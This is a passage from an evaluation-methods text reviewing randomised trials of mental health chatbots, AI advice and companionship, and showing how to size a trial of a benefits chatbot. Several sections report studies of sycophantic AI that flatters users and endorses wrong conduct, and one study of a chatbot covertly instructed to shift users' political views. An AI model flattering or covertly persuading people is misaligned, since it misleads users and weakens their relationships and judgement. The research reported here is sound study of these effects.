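Four meta-analyses from 2026 combine trials of mental health chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 trials of CBT chatbots, more than half of which were rule-based. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers only CBT chatbots that use AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials of generative chatbots. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational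 agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers trials with university students. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much further symptoms fell with a chatbot than in the control group.

| Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| CBT chatbots, passive control | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CBT chatbots, active control | 0.60 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| AI-based CBT chatbots, all controls | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
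| Generative chatbots, all controls | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Students, inactive or low-intensity control | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Students, active conversational control | −0.17 (not significant) | No reliable effect |

If active controls are a harder test, the effects in those trials should be smaller. In the first two rows, the effect on anxiety was smaller against active controls, but the effect on depression was slightly larger. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results somewhat weaken the argument that waiting lists exaggerate the effects of chatbots.

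The definition of "active" probably explains part of it. Gong and colleagues counted usual treatment as an active control, along with psychological placebos and other therapies. For someone with depression, usual treatment can mean a short appointment and a long wait, which is not much harder to improve on than a waiting list. The reviewers also compared separate trials, which had different chatbots and patients as well as different controls. A trial like Kuta and colleagues', which randomises people among a chatbot, an alternative and nothing, is a better guide to how much the control matters. The student review's comparison with another conversation partner is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but it combines only two results, and the plausible range runs from substantial benefit to substantial harm.

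The review of generative chatbots is the most relevant to current products, and its estimated effect on depression is small, at 0.21 SD, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers used a more cautious method. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to have a high risk of bias, and few trials followed participants for more than three months. Many of the trials tested models weaker than today's, so a current system might do better.

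Results vary so much between trials that the average effect is a poor predictor of how any one product will perform. In Gong and colleagues' review, the true effect on depression in a new setting would likely fall between an improvement of 1.23 SD and a deterioration of 0.13 SD.

### Choosing a comparison that fits the decision

The argument for using a waiting list as the comparison group is that many patients do wait for treatment. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth. National Elf Service notes that the head of an English mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy exceed a year. A health service that would otherwise offer these patients nothing needs to know whether a chatbot is better than no treatment.

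But a health service can nearly always offer a cheap alternative, such as a website, and many patients already have ChatGPT on their phones. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 22.2% of young adults had used AI tools for mental health advice. In future trials, some people on the waiting list will therefore be talking to a chatbot unless researchers ask them not to, as Kuta and colleagues did. If a general chatbot helps them, the new product will look less effective than it would against no help at all, though the comparison may give a fairer picture of what the product adds.

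The control should match the question a trial is meant to answer. A clinic deciding whether to pay for a specialised chatbot needs a comparison with a free one. Researchers testing whether the therapeutic content matters need a control that takes as much time as the chatbot and raises similar hopes of improvement. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review which controls researchers use.

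### Engagement as a proxy for benefit

Companies can measure engagement, such as messages sent or days active, without asking users anything. An app can't help people who don't open it, but high engagement isn't enough to show that it helped. On average, Therabot users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours using it. They also rated their *therapeutic alliance*, the sense of trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist, about as highly as patients in ordinary psychotherapy do.

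Van Swearingen and colleagues tested how well engagement predicts benefit among 1,284 people who used Ash in the first half of 2026. After four weeks, users reported small improvements of 0.14 to 0.26 SD in life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and how often they left home. People who used the app on more days improved slightly more; using it on ten more days was associated with an extra 0.27 points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. But once the researchers accounted for starting scores, active days, sessions and minutes each explained only about 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in these outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. The number of messages didn't significantly predict any of the four outcomes.

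Even these weak correlations may not reflect an effect of using the app. Someone whose life is improving may have more energy for self-help, while someone in a crisis may talk to a chatbot all night. The study included only people who completed the week 4 questionnaire, and the median participant had used Ash on 19 of 28 days, so it provides little evidence about people who tried the app and stopped using it.

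The Zenny trial had the same pattern within the chatbot group. Users who were more satisfied with the programme improved more, as did those who used it on more days. These correlations do not establish that making Zenny more enjoyable would make it more effective. As with O'Keefe's persuasive messages, they also did not show how Zenny compared with the alternative, and the websites did just as well.

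Comparing whole groups is more informative. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, yet the two groups improved about equally. The true gap in completion may be smaller, because the researchers measured completion differently in the two groups and ChatMind required a promotional code. The review of generative chatbots found that they were more engaging and seemed more empathetic than rule-based ones. In Gong and colleagues' review, however, AI-based chatbots reduced depression no more than rule-based ones (0.52 SD compared with 0.59 SD).

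Low engagement is still a useful warning, but high engagement is harder to interpret because it can mean that people are recovering, enjoying the company or finding it hard to stop.

### Harms that small trials miss

Trials of a few hundred people can detect moderate changes in average symptoms, but they can't establish that serious harm is rare. When no one among *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 106 people assigned to Therabot, that would be about 2.8%, or about 28,000 people if a million used the product.

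Proving that a chatbot increases a rare harm is harder still. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would attempt suicide during the study period without a chatbot, and that the chatbot doubles this to two in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need about this many people in each group:

2.8² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review had 5,686 participants in total. Many trials also exclude the people most at risk. The Ash pilot excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction. This was sensible for their protection, but it means the pilot's results don't apply to them.

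Researchers can also look for rare harms by checking conversations directly. Automatic filters flagged 76 of the 7,493 Ash sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed that the app had directed all of these users to appropriate help. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises that the filters had missed and found none. But the same rule of three means that up to about 0.25% of the unflagged sessions, or about 18, could have contained a missed crisis.

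Gradual harm is easier to overlook. After six weeks, only 5 of the 217 Ash users who answered the depression questionnaire had got worse. Another 82 people hadn't answered, and someone who is getting worse may be more likely to stop. If 10 of those 82 had also got worse, the rate would be 5% instead of 2.3%.

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that found 119 papers on the mental health harms of LLM chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots have problems such as making false statements and agreeing too much with users, or how these problems affect people. Trials could help answer these questions, but the review of generative chatbots found that few trials report much about safety.

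At least 41 mental health chatbots were on the market by 2019, and most claimed to provide therapy. Kuta and colleagues note that professionals had never reviewed many of them, and that it was unclear how regulations applied to them.

Supervision during a trial can also make a chatbot look safer than it would be as a product. Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. With about 100 active users sending 260 messages each, 13 corrections is roughly one for every 2,000 messages. That is close to perfect if replies are rated individually, but it is also about one correction for every eight users. The trial did not test what would happen if a company released the chatbot without this supervision.

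## AI advice and companionship

Many people seek advice or comfort from AI without downloading a therapy app. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial and found that a third had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

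When people use AI for advice or companionship, the people who rate a conversation are also the people who should benefit from it. This avoids one weakness of counterspeech ratings, which came from onlookers and experts. Users also know things about their own lives that nobody could learn from a transcript. But they usually rate the conversation as soon as it ends, before they have acted on the advice or found out whether it worked.

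### Following advice and feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked to it about hobbies and interests. The eight advice groups differed in the model's instructions, including whether it should stress safety and whether it should use the participant's questionnaire answers. About 95% of participants completed a second survey two to three weeks later.

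The advice was rarely harmful. The researchers trained a classifier on the judgements of clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors, then used it to screen every message. When they checked the flagged messages by hand, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all messages. The screening had blocked those messages, but without it 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one.

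People also acted on the advice. At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. GPT-4o made suggestions in both kinds of conversation. An LLM rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggestions were, and more than 60% of participants followed even those with the highest stakes.

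Participants rated the advice right after the conversation. Their stated intention to follow it predicted whether they did, and their surprise at it was a weaker predictor. Their ratings of how safe, concrete and valuable it was did not predict whether they followed it. Luettgau and colleagues analysed these answers together, so the ratings may still be related to behaviour through intention, even though they did not improve the prediction once intention was included. Asking people whether they intend to follow advice is therefore probably a better way to predict their behaviour than asking them to rate the advice.

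Following the advice did not lead to a detectable gain in well-being. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single score (scores of this kind usually have an SD close to 1). Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies, which isn't surprising after 20 minutes of thinking about a problem. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The two groups were equally likely to say that the advice they had followed made them feel better.

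Every group talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. It also wasn't a sensitive test of whether following the advice helps. At follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who had followed the advice than among those who had not. Suppose that the advice caused this entire difference. Discussing a personal issue led about 16 more people in every 100 to follow advice, so it should have raised the group's average by only:

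0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.018

An effect that small is well within the plausible range. But the advice probably didn't cause the whole difference. Among people who had only discussed hobbies, the difference in gains between those who followed the suggestions and those who didn't was at least as large (0.17). People who act on suggestions may have lives that are improving anyway.

Personal information helped a little. When GPT-4o had access to participants' questionnaire answers, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. They were still no better off than people who had talked about gardening or football.

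### Four weeks with a friendlier model

A single conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how friendly it was.

Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness with a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies towards some trait. They started with about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was "relationship-seeking", with features such as humour, displays of emotion and claims about personal experiences, while the other was formal and impersonal. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal ones more likely.

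The researchers then multiplied the vector by a number to set how friendly the model was. The trial used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, at five settings from −1 (the most impersonal) to +1 (the friendliest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The researchers steered the model with the vector instead of telling it to be friendly because a participant can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the friendliness of instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and that of steered models by less than 0.25.

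The table compares the two friendly settings with the two impersonal ones.

| Measure | Difference with friendlier models |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
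| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and contact with friends and family. The trial was large enough that the emotional health result is quite precise, with a plausible range of 0.05 SD in either direction. If friendliness had a worthwhile effect over four weeks, it should have shown up in the trial.

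The friendlier models' lead in engagement also shrank. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the impersonal models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, a fall of 62%. Engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the friendlier models and rose by about 0.19 for the impersonal ones. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, although it might equally have levelled off.

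This is a serious problem because developers usually collect ratings after one session. A developer who tested both kinds of model on new users would measure a lead nearly three times as large as the one that remained a month later. Testing more first-time users, or more careful ones, would not correct the error. Friendlier models also left people feeling slightly better right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month.

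Ratings of helpfulness matched the effects on health better than the other ratings did. Participants found the friendly and impersonal models about equally helpful from the first session to the last, and the two kinds of model had about the same effect on health. What a developer asks users therefore matters, because asking whether a model was engaging would have led to a different choice of model here than asking whether it was helpful.

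Participants grew more attached to the AI over the month but enjoyed it less. They became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Sadness rose faster among those with friendlier models. Participants also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between liking something and wanting it, which can diverge in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that for every 23 people given a friendly model instead of an impersonal one, one more would fall into this group. This estimate is shaky because it relies on each person's trend in sadness over only four weekly answers.

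The behavioural evidence of attachment is weaker. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. On average, participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to the friendlier models, partly because those who used the most impersonal model said goodbye surprisingly often.

A friendliness setting of +0.5 was the most appealing, since people found the friendliest model a little too friendly. Attachment also peaked at +0.5. A developer who adjusted friendliness to maximise engagement would therefore end up close to the setting that makes people most attached, without improving their health. The researchers scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 release scored about +0.3.

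As in the advice trial, everyone talked to an AI. Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,506 other people had one session and then a month without the AI, but they did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Comparing conversation topics is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to debate UK politics. After four weeks, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse in the personal group than in the politics group, a tiny difference in a direction few people would have guessed.

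Besides making the model friendlier, the steering vector made it more prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the apparent effects of friendliness may therefore come from the model's greater tendency to agree with users.

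### When users prefer to hear that they are right

Several experiments have tested sycophancy directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' responses endorsed what the poster had done.

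The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. Everyone rated the reply or the model, and said how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

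| Experiment | Rated quality | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality but were 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. This resembles the earlier invented example in which raters rewarded flattery that was bad for the recipient, except that here the raters were also the recipients.

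The effect appeared both in answers on a scale and in letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In the non-sycophantic condition, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Nobody sent these letters, though, so it's unclear how many people would have apologised in real life.

Labelling replies as AI-written didn't protect people from the effects of sycophancy. They rated these replies lower than the same replies labelled as human, but sycophancy changed their judgement just as much.

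There are two reasons for caution. First, willingness to apologise is a good outcome only for someone who did something wrong. The consensus was that participants were in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody could check who was at fault in the real ones, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. Second, every reply either approved or disapproved and none was neutral, so the experiments can't show whether flattery made people less willing to make amends or criticism made them more willing. This uncertainty doesn't affect a developer's choice between these two systems, because the better-rated one led to fewer apologies either way.

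*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) added a neutral AI to the comparison. In one study, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with an AI. After a single conversation, those who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. This is some evidence that criticism caused part of the effect in the earlier experiments, though the two projects measured different things.

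In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering, or had already done, something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Flattery could do more damage in these conversations than in ordinary use.

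Participants who used the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, unlike with Kirk and colleagues' friendly models. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people feel more understood by other humans or more open to being wrong. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.022 after correction), although they spent as much time with other people as before. Their satisfaction may have been lower because they now felt almost as understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less impressive.

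The loss of satisfaction is small and was not one of the trial's main outcomes. The lack of any benefit is more informative. It also shows that asking users about helpfulness doesn't solve the problem, because they rated one version as more helpful even though it did them no more good than the other.

Letting people choose doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate study, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Users may be able to tell good company from good advice, but a single overall preference doesn't separate the two.

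These trials used GPT-4o, an older model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the more recent GPT-5.4-mini: one with its usual behaviour, two made more sycophantic to different degrees, and one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the usual one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But the people who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

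Naveed and Fain also measured what people did with the help. In one study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An LLM judge that wasn't told which version each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. In the other study, 200 people discussed policy questions, and the version did not significantly affect how often they changed their minds. The version that did best on the accuracy test was not the one users rated best, and neither measure predicted these outcomes. With only about 50 people per version, though, either study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

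### Loneliness

Companionship is a harder test for AI than advice, because people can also get it from one another. Researchers at the University of British Columbia directly compared AI and human companionship in a trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted every day with a bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

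UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in that group, and by about 2% both in the group that talked to Sam, a chatbot, for two weeks and in the group that kept a one-sentence diary.

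Rating the interventions by their output would have ranked the wrong one first. The researchers found more empathy in Sam's messages than in those of the human partners. Students also reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, so a rating taken straight after a conversation might well have been good too.

The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that giving support matters as well as receiving it. The students expressed much more empathy to their human partners than to Sam. Li's explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary the opportunity to give support separately. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend and, for example, invite someone to a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end, while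 few of those with Sam kept chatting.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Petrova points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, acknowledges that an AI companion might do more for older people who live alone and have few chances to meet anyone. But for a university that wants to help new students, an AI companion is unlikely to do better than pairing students with each other, which is cheap and helps two people at once.

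Earlier experiments had results more favorable to AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes studies in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, however. A short conversation with a chatbot may well feel much like one with a stranger, and the difference may emerge only if the stranger becomes an acquaintance.

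There is also some evidence of a lasting benefit. In the trial of the Flourish app, Cachia and colleagues found that loneliness improved more among students with the app than among those on the waiting list (p = 0.038). The effect was very small, and a waiting list is easier to outperform than another student.

### Getting the partner one asked for

People's ratings of emotional support also depend on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of this choice. After a five-minute text conversation, 944 people rated how empathetic their partner had been and how much they had enjoyed talking.

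People who had asked for an AI and got one gave clearly higher empathy ratings than people with a human partner. Those who had asked for a human but got an AI rated it no more empathetic than people rated the humans. Yet an LLM judge found the same level of empathy in the AI's replies to both groups. An expert reading the transcripts could not have predicted who would feel supported, just as the text of a Grok fact check can't show how readers from each party will react to Grok's name.

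This result makes it harder to interpret the many studies in which people rate AI as more empathetic than humans. If most participants in a study are happy to talk to an AI, its average rating will probably be higher than among people who have to use one because no human is available. The title slightly overstates the finding, because Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but not the preference. They can't tell whether choosing an AI makes people rate it higher or whether people who like AI both choose it and rate it well. The random assignment was also imperfect, because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead.

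Talking to the AI made people more likely to say they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants did not choose their partner this time, and the trial randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Across the three groups, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

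Willingness to confide in an AI rose in the two groups that could talk about themselves, from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but hardly changed in the non-personal group. Because the trial assigned topics at random, it is good evidence that confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do so again. It is less clear how many people this applies to, because the trial enrolled 2,539 people but the analysis left out everyone who dropped out, missed too many sessions or skipped a survey.

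This analysis doesn't report whether anyone was better off. Its participants said what they would do, but nobody checked whom they turned to afterwards. The shift in demand is also weak evidence of benefit, because Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted more AI companionship even after a month that had not improved their health.

An earlier paper on the same trial did measure loneliness. 404 Media reports that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to chat, and a lonely person has more reason to keep chatting after the required five minutes.

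### Longer use and more vulnerable users

Apart from the six-week Flourish trial, none of these trials lasted longer than about a month, and they mostly recruited ordinary adults or students. Clinicians worry most about people who already have serious problems and talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and an average over the general population is little evidence about them. In the advice trial, 6–8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, by the follow-up. The rate was about the same whether they had discussed a personal issue or a hobby. This is reassuring about a single short conversation, but it doesn't show that long, repeated conversations are safe.

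The models have also changed. For example, newer assistants can remember a user across many conversations. Kirk and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving half of their participants a model with summaries of earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how much they liked the model and none on their health. Better memory over a longer period might have a larger effect.

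The benefits of AI emotional support seem to fade over time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the long-term estimate is based on few of them.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points among those who had used it and by 7.26 points in the control group, a difference of 0.26 SD. Nearly three-quarters of the users' improvement would probably have happened anyway, since most people get over a breakup eventually. The analysis was exploratory, and only 173 people answered the one-month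 survey. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that every benefit of a conversation disappears within weeks. Unlike a friendly chat, a purpose-built session may give people something they can keep using.

Researchers have had to rely on observation to study effects over longer periods than the trials cover. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Folk told 404 Media that people who increased their use of chatbots tended to be a little lonelier later, and that people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more. He avoided calling this a spiral, since other events in someone's life could cause both. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and links this to less contact with other people. These studies can't separate the effect of the companion from people's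 reasons for wanting one.

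## Designing a trial of downstream effects

Suppose a city council wants to offer families a chatbot that helps them claim benefits. Many eligible families never apply, because the rules are complicated and the forms are long. The chatbot asks about a family's income, rent and children, explains which benefits the family could get and helps fill in the forms. Experts have rated its answers highly, and the council wants to know whether the chatbot leaves families better off.

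### Choosing the outcome and the comparison

The most important outcome is how many families receive money they are entitled to. Satisfaction and submitted forms are easier to measure, but a family can like the chatbot and still submit a claim that officials reject. The council could therefore count the families receiving a new benefit six months after the offer. Its payment records cover every family, including those who would ignore a survey. A second count after a year would show whether families kept the money, since some may have to repay it or miss a renewal.

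Families without the chatbot still have the council's website, a phone line and perhaps an advice charity. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends that, before the launch, evaluators record exactly what this "business as usual" consists of. Both groups should get the same letter on the same day, except that one group's letter links to the chatbot and the other's to the website. If only the chatbot group got a letter, evaluators might attribute the effect of a reminder to the chatbot. This was the main weakness of the Chinese vaccine trial.

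Some families in the comparison group will ask ChatGPT for help, as people on the waiting list for a therapy chatbot might. The experts interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) saw this as a growing difficulty. The council needn't forbid it, but it should ask a sample of families what they used, because the answer may be quite different in two years.

An average can hide serious mistakes. The chatbot might tell an eligible family that it doesn't qualify, or encourage an ineligible one to claim money it later has to repay. The UK guidance describes a hypothetical AI system whose mistakes are similarly hard to see. It flags suspicious grant applications, and officials can count rejections but can't easily tell which ones were wrong, so the evaluators also compare how many applicants appeal successfully. Counting appeals would miss families who believe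 the chatbot and never apply, so the council should have a human adviser re-examine a random sample of the families the chatbot told they didn't qualify.

Before the first letter goes out, the council should preregister its main outcome, sample size and analysis. The main analysis should count every family in the group it was assigned to, whether or not the family opened the chatbot. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to specify in advance how they will look for differences between subgroups, since testing many subgroups makes false positives likely. The plan should also state how many wrong refusals would lead the council to stop the trial.

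### How many families the trial needs

Suppose that 40% of eligible families would get a new benefit without the chatbot, and that using it raises this by 20 percentage points. If every family offered the chatbot used it, the number of families per group for 80% power would be about:

2.8² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.20² ≈ 94

(This is the formula behind the power calculation for the trial on X, rearranged to give the sample size.)

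Now suppose that only 25% of the families use it, and that the offer does nothing for the rest. The average effect over everyone offered the chatbot is a quarter of the effect on users, or 5 points. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many families:

2.8² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.05² ≈ 1,505

The council can't avoid this by comparing users with everyone else, because the two groups would differ from the start, as in the Sichuan trial. It could instead put a "get help" button on its website and randomise the people who click it to either the chatbot or the existing guidance. Nearly everyone would then use what they were offered, and a few hundred families might be enough. The result would apply only to people who look for help, so it wouldn't show how many families the council could reach with a letter.

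Researchers can overestimate how many participants will encounter the intervention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some participants, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. They expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for all groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

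After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 SD compared with people whose chatbot had no such instruction. A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. Only a little of this gap arises because 40% of participants never encountered the topic. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did, it still averaged only about 0.057 SD among them (0.034 divided by 0.60). The rest is probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Nobody rated how good the arguments were, although an AI model checked whether each mention sounded natural.

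The council's trial grows again if schools hand out the letters and the council assigns whole schools to one group or the other. Families at the same school tend to have similar outcomes, perhaps because they share a helpful school secretary or live near the same advice centre. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity, as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools. With 100 families per school and a correlation of 0.02, the sample must grow by a factor of:

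1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

| Design | Families needed per group |
|---|---|
| Every family offered the chatbot uses it | 94 |
| A quarter use it | 1,505 |
| A quarter use it, and the council assigns whole schools | 4,486 |

Even a correlation of 0.02 nearly triples the required size of the trial, to about 45 schools in each group. The 100 families in a school provide only as much information as about 34 unrelated families (100 divided by 2.98), and 200 families per school would provide only as much as about 40. The council would gain much more from adding schools than from adding families at the same schools. Adjusting for last year's claims could also help, because it removes some of the variation that existed before the trial.

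### When families share the chatbot or stop answering

The usual reason to assign whole schools is that parents talk to one another. If the council assigned families individually, some in the comparison group would get the link from a friend. If 5% of the comparison group used the chatbot, the difference in use between the groups would fall from 25 points to 20, and the expected effect would fall from 5 points to 4. The trial would then need about 1.56 times as many families (5² / 4²), still far fewer than if it assigned whole schools. With these numbers, assigning schools would require fewer families only if more than about one in ten comparison families would use the chatbot under individual assignment.

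A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the trial would still understate the effect of the offer. Personal access codes would limit sharing and show how much of it happened, but they wouldn't reveal when a parent learns about a benefit from the chatbot and mentions it at the school gate. If that is likely to be common, the council should assign schools after all, preferably ones that are far apart. Paskov and colleagues' experts also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used a tool meant for the other group.

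Dropout can be a worse problem than sharing because it can produce an apparent effect when the chatbot has none. Suppose that the council relied on a survey, that the chatbot did nothing, and that 400 of the 1,000 families in each group got a new benefit. In the chatbot group, 90% of the families who got a benefit answer the survey, perhaps out of gratitude, but only 60% of those who didn't. In the comparison group, 75% of families answer, whether or not they got a benefit.

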